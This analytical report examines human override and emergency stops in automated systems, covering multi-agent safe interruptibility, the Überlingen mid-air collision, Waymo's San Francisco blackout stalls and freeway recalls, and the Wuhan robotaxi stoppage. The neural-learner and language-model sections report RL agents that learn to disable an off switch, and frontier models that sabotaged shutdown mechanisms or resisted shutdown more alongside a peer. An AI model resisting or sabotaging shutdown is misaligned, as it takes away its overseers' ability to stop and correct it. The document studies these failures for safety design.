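Ensuring that exploration never ends becomes much harder as the number of agents grows. To guarantee it, El Mhamdi and colleagues let exploration fade slowly, at a rate that depends on the number of agents, m, and the number of visits to a state, n. Their printed formula uses the m-th root of n, which appears to be a slip, because the probability that all the agents explore at once without interruption then falls as 1/n², too fast for exploration to go on for ever. Using the 2m-th root instead repairs the proof, and for one agent it gives the square root that Orseau and Armstrong used.

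With the corrected root and the formula's free constants set to 1, each agent explores with probability 1/n^(1/2m) and obeys a stop command with probability θ = 1 − 1/n^(1/2m).

| Agents | Exploration after 10,000 visits | Stop commands obeyed after 10,000 visits | Visits until exploration falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 10⁸ |
| 5 | 40% | 60% | 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 63% | 37% | 10⁴⁰ |

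An emergency stop that works 37 per cent of the time would be unacceptable. A smaller constant makes the stop more reliable but leaves the agents fewer uninterrupted steps to learn from. The schedule assumes the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that real systems could use a faster schedule. Even so, this kind of training seems better suited to a simulator, where a failed stop would not hurt anyone.

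The proofs also assume that the number of states is finite and small enough for a table, and that every agent sees the state of the whole system. Few distributed systems meet these assumptions. A power-grid controller may see only part of the grid, and a car's cameras can capture too many different scenes to list in a table.

### Learners with neural networks

Modern systems usually replace the table with a neural network, which estimates values or chooses actions directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two such learners on a simulated robot that had to pass through a corridor where it had a 50 per cent chance of being interrupted. The robot could disable the interruptions by taking a longer route and stepping on a button. A2C, which adjusts its behaviour directly towards higher reward, learned to use the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did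 not, but only because the researchers had changed its code to learn from the action that actually happened rather than the one it had proposed.

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the behaviour it is following ("on-policy", like Sarsa and A2C) or can learn about a different one ("off-policy", like Q-learning). *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that the difference depends instead on whether the quantity the algorithm maximises includes the effects of the override. A version of Sarsa that updates on its own intended action ignored the off switch, as Q-learning did, even though it is on-policy. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the switch, and so did an evolution strategy, which tries many variants and keeps those with the highest total reward.

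An algorithm that ignores overrides can also ignore damage to the robot's controls. In another of their tests, the robot could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that disabled the switch avoided it. The first pair treated a supervisor's correction and damage to the robot's own controls as the same kind of event and disregarded both.

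Overrides can also impair a robot's performance after its training is over. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone flying among ten other aircraft, guided by a neural network with a memory of recent events. Overrides of one or two seconds filled that memory with manoeuvres the network had not chosen. In 15 per cent of paired flights, the overridden drone collided after regaining control, while the drone flown without an override did not. Longer overrides did more harm than several short ones, and wiping the memory at the handover increased the harm.

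The researchers had already kept the network from learning from its proposed actions during overrides, much as El Mhamdi and colleagues recommend, but this did not prevent enough collisions. Giving the network data on when somebody had overridden it and what it had proposed cut collisions to between 4 and 6 per cent. The test involved only one learning drone in a flat, simplified airspace, so it supports the idea of an interruption signal but does not test a shared one.

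### Should a machine learn from a stop?

A more basic drawback of safe interruptibility is that the learner ignores each press of the switch, even though a press is evidence of what the human wants, as it is in the off-switch game.

Much work in robotics takes the opposite approach and trains robots to avoid interventions. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) examine training with a reward of −1 for each emergency stop and 0 for everything else. In their example, a supervisor stops a simulated lander that descends too fast near the ground. A learner trained only to avoid stops kept away from the ground and never landed. Pronovost et al. fixed this by also keeping the learner close to its earlier behaviour, which already contained some knowledge of the task.

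Their method is useful when a stop always means that the machine did something wrong and the supervisor is always free to press the button. Adam is not free to brake, and penalizing every stop would reward his car for any situation where he is afraid to brake. As a compromise, the cars could discard the interruptions while engineers study the records and correct the reward by hand.

Language-model agents raise a related concern. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), models resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present. The models had already been trained, so these experiments do not show whether they learned to resist from earlier interruptions. But the results suggest that testing agents one at a time can miss some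 resistance, as it would with Adam's and Bob's cars.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stop mechanisms that operate outside an agent's reasoning loop and that the agent cannot tamper with. These would help against sabotage but would not help Adam, whose brake already lies outside the car's software and works every time. Stopping has become dangerous because of what Bob's car learned. Using the override can therefore make H4, the premise that stopping is safer than going on, false.

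The example also weakens D1, because a human who interrupts one car can cause a fault in another, even if the two share no parts or programs. It gives some support to C3, because a single program driving both cars would record every interruption and could learn as one agent, so Orseau and Armstrong's simpler guarantee would apply. Distributed learners can get a similar guarantee, but only if they share the interruption signal.

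## The Überlingen collision, where a controller and an automatic system gave opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on board died. An air traffic controller had told one crew to descend, and seven seconds later an automatic system in their cockpit told them to climb. They obeyed the controller and descended. The other crew, whom the controller had not addressed, obeyed their own automatic system and also descended. As with Adam's and Bob's cars, a human command to one vehicle endangered another vehicle that had not received it.

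### How TCAS works

The automatic system was the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), called ACAS in international rules. It is a form of distributed control because each aircraft carries its own unit and the units need no ground equipment. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the final report by the German accident investigators, the BFU, describes the system.

A TCAS unit sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The unit works out the distance from the time a reply takes and the direction from its antenna. Every second, it recalculates how long remains until the two aircraft are closest. At cruising altitude it can issue two kinds of message:

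- **A traffic advisory** comes up to 48 seconds before the closest approach. A voice says "traffic, traffic", and the crew look for the other aircraft but do not yet manoeuvre.
- **A resolution advisory** comes up to 35 seconds before. A voice gives a command such as "climb, climb". The pilot should respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

If both aircraft carry TCAS, their units exchange messages so that one issues a climb command and the other a descend command. The units give priority to advisories that keep the flight paths from crossing, so the lower aircraft normally descends. At Überlingen the aircraft were only about 50 feet apart in altitude, and that difference determined which crew got which command.

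This coordination makes it more dangerous for a crew to ignore its advisory. The other aircraft's unit is already set to the opposite direction and has fewer options left, so that aircraft is less well protected than if the disobedient one had carried no TCAS at all. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, gave this explanation in training guidance from 1997, which it reissued with its *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002).

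### The controller's slower picture

A controller is a human coordinator who sees all the aircraft in an area and assigns their routes and altitudes minutes ahead. TCAS acts only if this planning fails, so air traffic as a whole is under hybrid control.

A controller sees more of the airspace than a TCAS unit does, but the information is older. The radar screen in Zurich, whose control centre was responsible for the airspace over Überlingen, refreshed every 12 seconds. The controller took almost eight seconds to speak the first order to descend. The two aircraft were approaching each other at about 365 metres per second, so if the radar data was 12 seconds old when he began the order, they would be about 7 kilometres closer by the end of it than the screen had shown. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reported on a safety notice that gave the controller's slower and less accurate radar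 as the reason to trust the TCAS advisory first.

TCAS did not transmit its advisories to the ground, so the controller could learn of one only if a pilot reported it by radio.

### The night of 1 July 2002

Two controllers were on the night shift in Zurich, but one went to rest at about 21:15. (Times are in Coordinated Universal Time, two hours behind local time.) The management of Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the centre, had tolerated this practice for years. The remaining controller had to plan the traffic, direct it by radar and cover some of the supervisor's duties.

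Technicians were reorganising the centre's airspace sectors that night, and their work put the radar system into a fallback mode without its visual collision alert. The controller did not realise the alert was missing. According to the BFU, it would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The technicians had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault.

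One aircraft was a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona. The other was a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots, flying from Bergamo to Brussels.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew report that they are at 36,000 feet, which the Boeing reached 21 seconds earlier. The aircraft are about 120 km apart, and the controller does not notice the conflict. |
| 21:33:24 | An alert warns controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany. They try to telephone Zurich eleven times without success. |
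| 21:33:49 | The last moment at which an order to descend would preserve the required separation passes. |
| 21:34:42 | Both TCAS units issue traffic advisories. |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The aircraft are 13 km apart. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend. |
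| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear them. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. The radar screen refreshes and shows the Boeing's descent for the first time. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The controller was late because he was also handling a delayed Airbus on its way to Friedrichshafen airport. He had to move between two workstations with different radio frequencies, and he lost time trying to telephone the airport. Once the Tupolev began to descend, he thought he had solved the problem and went back to the Airbus.

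In the Tupolev's cockpit, a pilot with no assigned duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS said "climb". The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second order ended the discussion. The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, but it was ahead to the left. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not given his order first.

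The Boeing's crew followed TCAS correctly. They took 23 seconds to tell the controller that they were doing so, partly because his exchange with the Tupolev occupied the frequency and partly because the copilot was returning from the lavatory. Both pilots then began to speak at once, and as their message ended, a call from the Airbus came in at the other workstation.

### Either order alone would have worked

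The controller's first order came a minute too late to preserve the required separation, but early enough to prevent a collision. The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below their original altitude, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about that far beneath it. The BFU cites simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, in which the aircraft also passed safely when both crews followed their TCAS advisories.

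The timings allow an estimate of the other outcomes. A pilot who reacted after five seconds and climbed or descended at 1,500 feet per minute would have changed altitude by roughly 700 feet before the collision.

| | Boeing stays level | Boeing obeys TCAS and descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev obeys the controller and descends** | About 1,100 feet apart | Collision |
| **Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs** | About 700 feet apart | About 1,400 feet apart |

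In the one fatal combination, each crew obeyed a different authority. A rule that both crews always obey the controller, or that both always obey TCAS, would have prevented this collision.

TCAS could also reverse its advisories during an encounter, which allowed it to respond when a crew disobeyed one. But it did this only if the aircraft that had been higher was now more than 100 feet below the other. The two aircraft descended at almost the same rate and stayed less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS issued no reversal. Engineers had developed a correction, CP 112, before the accident. Eurocontrol calculated that CP 112 would have produced a reversal, and that the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had followed that reversal.

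### The near-collision over Japan

A similar conflict had arisen 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10, were on intersecting courses near Yaizu. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the controller noticed the danger but ordered the 747 to descend when he should have ordered the DC-10 to. TCAS then told the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend.

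The 747's captain could see the DC-10's vapour trail. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, he thought that descending would resolve the conflict and that the controller had taken the whole traffic situation into account. He therefore kept descending, while the DC-10's crew also descended, following their TCAS instruction.

The journalist Fullbrook reported that the aircraft came within 10 metres of each other. The DC-10's pilot saw what was happening and pulled up, and the 747's crew dived more steeply. That dive prevented a collision but injured people in the cabin. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) reported injuries to 88 passengers and 12 crew members. There were 427 people on the 747, according to SKYbrary's *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*.

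The Japanese investigators recommended that ICAO put more emphasis on following TCAS when a controller disagrees. Their report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

### Ambiguous rules and the change of 2003

The BFU named two immediate causes of the Überlingen collision: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against their advisory. It also named systemic causes, including the staffing in Zurich and rules for TCAS that were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The contradictions appeared in several documents:

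- ICAO's training guidance of 1997 told pilots to follow TCAS if a controller gave a conflicting instruction. Its operating procedures, however, left pilots free to use their "best judgement" in resolving a conflict.
- The manufacturer's guide said that pilots must follow an advisory. It also called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller came first.
- The Tupolev's operating manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre against an advisory.

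The Tupolev's captain could therefore find support for his decision in the manual, although the manual also prohibited it. The crew had no simulator training with TCAS, and their airline said they had never had to respond to it in flight.

In August 2002, ICAO wrote to its member states, asking them to stress the importance of following TCAS. It then changed the operating procedures, as its *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains. The text that took effect in 2003 requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

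Pilots may still decline an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings about a stall, windshear (a sudden change in the wind) or the ground also take precedence over TCAS. The pilot keeps a limited veto over the advisory, but neither the pilot nor the controller may redirect the aircraft in the opposite direction.

### How current systems and rules settle the conflict

The same order of precedence applies today. European rules require airlines to have procedures for pilots to follow a resolution advisory (RA) even when it conflicts with the vertical part of a controller's instruction, according to SKYbrary's *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*. A pilot who cannot comply with the controller for this reason says "unable, TCAS RA".

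Controllers already had a matching rule in 2002. Once a pilot reports that an advisory has made the aircraft leave its assigned path, the controller must not try to change its course and is not responsible for separating it from other affected aircraft until the crew return to their clearance. This rule depends on the controller hearing the report, which did not happen in Zurich. The BFU therefore recommended that aircraft transmit their advisories to controllers automatically, and ICAO planned to study the idea.

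TCAS version 7.1 includes a later form of the reversal correction. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the advisory while the pilots monitor. ACAS X, a successor to TCAS, still coordinates advisories between aircraft but selects them from tables that engineers calculated in advance with a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold.

These arrangements work fully only when both aircraft have suitable equipment. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it can coordinate advisories only with another unit that issues them. Aero Corner's *A Government Inspection Jet Crossed an ANA 767's Approach Path at Haneda* describes a more recent near miss in Tokyo and reports that the Japanese transport ministry had not said which collision-avoidance system the jet carried.

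### Does the case count against human override?

Überlingen is a counterexample to the claim that a human override is always safer. Both TCAS units worked as designed, and their advisories would have prevented the collision if one captain had not overridden his by obeying the controller. The controller did not knowingly overrule a machine, because he gave his first order before the resolution advisory and never learned of it.

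Pilots keep some control under TCAS because they usually carry out its advice by hand, but the rules no longer let them use their own judgment about whether to climb or descend. The BFU argues that a pilot has no better basis for that decision than TCAS. The view out of the window can mislead, especially at night, and even in daylight the 747's captain could see the other aircraft and still chose wrongly.

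Defenders of human control can also blame conditions at the Zurich centre. Johnson (2004) argued in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, written for Eurocontrol, that the technical work had deprived controllers of necessary support and created an "error inducing" environment. Skyguide accepted criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The BFU, however, concluded that the fallback radar was good enough for safe operations and that one controller could have handled the three aircraft. A better-run centre would probably have prevented this accident, but the near-collision over Japan began when a controller simply addressed the wrong aircraft.

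A stronger reply is that the case supports only a narrow kind of machine authority. TCAS chooses only whether an aircraft should climb or descend, for less than a minute, to prevent one kind of accident. It also needs every crew to follow the same rule. The BFU says that TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide rely on it and comply with it. The case therefore gives little support to machine authority over broader decisions, or to local collision avoidance among drones that follow different rules.

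The Überlingen collision also does not show that central control is always worse. If the controller had acted a minute earlier, TCAS would not have needed to intervene. A central computer with fresh data and a direct link to both aircraft might also have avoided the delays he faced. However, it would have had to keep working during the maintenance that disabled part of Zurich's equipment but did not affect the TCAS units.

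The case weakens H2, because the Zurich controller noticed the danger late and neither he nor the Tupolev's captain realised that the Boeing was descending. It also counts against H3, because the Karlsruhe controllers noticed the danger two minutes before the collision but could not get a warning through. The nearest equivalent of H4 here is the premise that overriding the machine is safer than letting it continue, which became false once the two TCAS units had coordinated their advisories.

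The collision strongly supports D2, since the TCAS units had much fresher information than the controller. It also supports D3, but only for agents that exchange messages and obey the result. It supports D1 less, because both aircraft carried the same model of TCAS, with the same gap in its reversal logic. It also partly supports C2, the premise that one decision-maker avoids conflicts, although the 2003 rule achieved this for the last seconds before a collision by giving precedence to the distributed system.

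## The San Francisco power cut and driverless cars waiting for human confirmation

During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, driverless cars stood in the road waiting for confirmation from humans who could not respond fast enough. This differed from the failure at Überlingen, where a crew obeyed a human who had less information than the machine in their cockpit.

On 20 December, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in San Francisco, Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But in some cases, a car sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it could go. So many requests came in at once that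 a backlog formed, and cars stopped at or in the middle of intersections.

Counts of the stalled cars vary. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both put the number above 1,500, but Waymo told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. The larger figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, or about two per car.

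At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, its director said in testimony that The Voice of San Francisco reported, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo eventually suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars that did not leave on their own. First responders moved two of them.

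### What the car asks and who has the last word

Waymo described its remote assistance in a February 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). The cars' requests range from checking whether a car is clean or occupied to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed. It keeps making its own decisions, and may keep driving, while the assistant looks at the scene. The assistant normally answers within seconds, but the car has usually resolved the question by then.

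At the dark signals, however, a car that had asked for confirmation waited until an assistant dealt with the request, according to Waymo's filing with the regulator. The car needed a "yes" to go and could still remain stopped after getting one, so the car and the assistant each had a veto over moving.

In terms of the off-switch game, silence meant "stop", and a car that stops in front of an ambulance does harm.

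According to Waymo's letter, a car that loses its connection to the assistants can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. In the blackout, such a car might therefore have caused less trouble than one that was still connected but had no assistant free to answer it. A time limit would fix this by making a car that has waited a minute for an answer act as if it had lost its connection.

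Assistants had little power to clear the streets. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but it is meant for moving a car off a high-speed road onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. A deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department told the city's supervisors that remote staff sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it.

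The car's ability to reject bad advice is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US transport safety board, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a query to an assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant replied "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the mistake was not peculiar to the assistant. The car's uncertainty about the signals had prompted the query, and it also left the car little basis for rejecting the answer.

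### The arithmetic of the queue

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent during the blackout or how many assistants were working, so the following numbers are illustrative. If 40 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, they can answer 80 requests a minute. If the cars send 120 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 every minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
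|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 seconds |
| 5 | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 | 400 | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 800 | 10 minutes |

Delays continue after the surge ends. If requests fall to 60 a minute after the first ten minutes, the assistants reduce the backlog by only 20 requests a minute and need another 20 minutes to clear it.

The table assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate. In a real fleet the rate would fall as the queue grew, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose there are 660 cars and each drives for five minutes between requests. Without a queue, they would send 120 requests a minute. If the assistants answer 80 a minute, the queue stops growing when 220 cars are waiting, and each car waits 2 minutes 45 seconds. The assistants are helping another 40, so 260 of the 660 cars are standing still.

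Delays grow longer on real streets because cars block one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If three are lined up at a signal, an assistant who answers the last one first gets no car moving. Smith suspected that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone would. He added that the problem may be hard to fix if the company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system.

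Waymo later told the city that it had created a form of triage for operational problems, and that the surge in requests from cars had slowed its answers on the first-responder hotline. Its letter suggests that both services draw on the same people, because the team that deals with police and firefighters is among the roughly 70 assistants on duty. If so, this is a serious design fault, because calls about a blocked ambulance had to compete for staff with requests from the cars blocking it.

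### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from two quantities. Interaction time, IT, is how long the person spends on a robot each time it needs attention. Neglect time, NT, is how long the robot then works acceptably by itself. The formula is

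fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT.

If each request takes half a minute and a car drives for 30 minutes between requests, one assistant can support 61 cars, and 40 assistants can support 2,440. If a blackout makes the cars ask after every five minutes of driving, one assistant can support only 11 cars, and 40 assistants can support 440. At half a minute per request, Waymo's ratio of about 43 cars to one assistant would require each car to drive for at least 21 minutes between requests.

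Fan-out is an average, and it works as a guide to staffing when cars run into difficulties at different times. A power cut makes hundreds of cars need help at once, so staffing that is generous on ordinary days can still fail badly.

The formula also leaves out the time robots spend waiting for a person who is busy or has not yet noticed a problem. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added these delays to a simulation of one operator with several drones. The estimated number of drones the operator could handle fell by up to 67 per cent. Most of the loss came from the operator failing to keep track of the situation, which more staff or shorter tasks would not necessarily fix.

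### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the human part of an automated system tends to fail when people need it most. Her examples came from process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the hardest ones. Operators also lose their skill at tasks they seldom perform, and they need time to work out what is happening before they can act sensibly, but have very little time in an emergency. Bainbridge concluded that a more advanced system may depend more on its operator.

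Parts of Bainbridge's argument do not apply to Waymo's assistants. She doubted that people can watch a machine attentively for long when almost nothing goes wrong, but the assistants respond to requests from the cars instead of monitoring them. They also answer requests all day, so they stay in practice for the common ones.

The rest of the argument fits this case well. An assistant sees only the scenes that the software found ambiguous, doesn't know what led up to them, and has seconds to judge. The blackout created many more of these scenes. Each improvement in the software removes the easiest requests first, which leaves the assistants with fewer but harder ones.

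### More independent cars, and the critics

Waymo blamed the scale of the outage and the rush of confirmation requests. It had introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its main remedy was a software update that gives every car information about regional power cuts, so that it can cross dark intersections "more decisively" and request confirmation less often. At a city hearing in March 2026, company representatives said they had also improved staffing for major incidents, but they gave no numbers.

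If the update lengthened the driving time between requests from 5 to 15 minutes, the 40 assistants in the example could support 1,240 cars instead of 440. Without the update, Waymo would need a total of about 113 assistants to support that many cars, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day.

The drawback is that there is one fewer human check. How much that matters depends on how often an assistant's answer prevented a mistake at a dark signal, which nobody outside the company knows. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose even how often their assistants help. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo also initially withheld the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets.

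Critics thought the company had drawn too narrow a lesson. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. He thought the lack of an adequate plan for many cars needing help at once was a bigger problem than how one car handles a dark traffic signal. He told Reuters, in a report carried by Insurance Journal as *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An update for power cuts would only partly prepare them for an earthquake, which can also block roads and bring down the phone network.

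Missy Cummings, the robotics researcher who co-wrote the 2008 drone study, wants the US government to regulate remote assistance and require backup staff for catastrophic failures. She argues that remote staff exist for the moments when the automation does not respond as it should. She and Koopman both favour extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. This makes sense given the queue, because a fleet's requests for help in a disaster increase with the number of cars in the affected area, even though its ordinary requests may be falling.

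Smith thinks SAE International's level 3 is arguably a better label than level 4 for a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, until somebody answers. The distinction matters because a level 3 system may depend on a human to take over, and a driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley had also called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and overwhelmed retrieval crews. At least the last two problems occurred to some degree in San Francisco.

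Making cars more independent and giving them more human backup are compatible remedies. But Waymo's update does not help a car that still needs human confirmation. Smith's demand for a minimum standard of stopping is more useful in that case, because it applies whatever the cause of the delay.

### Orders from people on the street

During the blackout, the cars waited too long for remote human confirmation. In autumn 2026, several Waymo cars kept driving when people at the scene wanted them to stop or stay out.

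Police officers and road crews routinely override drivers with hand signals, cones and parked vehicles. These count as overrides because the law gives them precedence over the usual rules of the road. They have no electronic link to a driverless car, so they work only if its software detects them and interprets them correctly.

On 9 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another Waymo car encountered a "traffic break" on Highway 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that crews can clear debris or an accident ahead. Human drivers generally work out that they should stay behind, even though there is no sign or signal for the rule. The Waymo car moved briefly onto the shoulder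 to overtake before the police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The company then took its cars off freeways in every other market.

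Cars had entered construction zones in May too, and Waymo had already recalled its fleet over the problem. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, gives two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. The second cause is more troubling for human override, because a car that recognises a closure and drives in anyway has treated a prohibition as one consideration among several. Giving shutdown instructions strict priority is supposed to prevent that kind of weighing.

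Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November. Both appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

- **Closed freeway lanes.** Cars could enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. Rivers counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. Waymo is still working on a permanent remedy, and for now it keeps the cars off freeways.
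- **Manually controlled intersections.** Cars could fail to stay stopped for an officer's hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

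The collision points to a weakness of hand signals as an override. An emergency-stop button on a factory machine stays pressed until somebody resets it, but a passing bus can hide an officer's raised hand while the order still stands. A human driver remembers the order. The software has to retain it too, so it needs rules for how long an order lasts and what cancels it.

A driverless car also has to decide whose orders to follow. Hogan asks what it should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. If it obeys everybody, it is open to pranks and robbery, but if it demands proof of authority, it may ignore a road worker in an emergency. The same problem arises with the toddler in the off-switch game.

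An electronic order avoids some of these problems because a car can verify who sent it and doesn't need a clear view to receive it. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices, but the company's representative would not commit to that at the March hearing. California's rules on closing areas to driverless cars take a similar approach. But such orders still pass through the company, which was hard to reach on the night of the blackout. Officers on the street therefore need a signal that the car itself can recognize.

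It is uncertain whether a software update will be enough. Waymo updated its cars in late 2025 to stop them passing school buses, but most of the violations federal investigators are now examining happened after the company said it had deployed that fix.

### Effect on the premises

The blackout weakens three of the four premises for human override. No human was watching the cars (H2), so human help depended on the cars requesting it, and the answers came late (H3). Stopping was often worse than going on (H4), as the delayed ambulance shows. On the freeways, by contrast, H2 and H4 held. Police officers and road crews knew at once that the cars should not be there, and a car that stayed behind the police or out of the closure would have been safer. The override failed because the software did not act on it. Both episodes support H1, though Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark signals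 and had not prepared for as many at once as the blackout caused.

D1 fares badly here. The cars made separate decisions on separate computers, but they ran similar software in the same blackout and relied on the same pool of assistants. Unlike a robotaxi fleet in Wuhan, they did not all halt at once, but their individual requests together amounted to a common-cause failure. D3 also fares badly, because cars that ignored one another's positions in the jam blocked one another.

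The case gives some support to C1, because only somebody with a view of the whole city could tell which car to free first, and Waymo's remedy sends central information about outages to every car. It also gives some support to the part of C3 about stopping, because the company could order a whole fleet to park and later removed it from every freeway. But the company was also the bottleneck for each car that needed an answer. The case favours a coordinator that informs the fleet and withdraws it if necessary, and cars that can get out of the way without asking the coordinator.

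## The Wuhan stoppage, where a robotaxi fleet halted at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis in the central Chinese city of Wuhan stopped in traffic at about the same time. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Waymo's cars in San Francisco, by contrast, stalled one after another as their requests for help piled up.

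### The evening of 31 March

Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer in a video cited by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 cars had stopped. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) later put the number at 80 to 100. An AI-generated digest beside the Caixin report puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars in late 2024. If that is right, most of the fleet either kept going or was off the road at the time, and nobody has published which.

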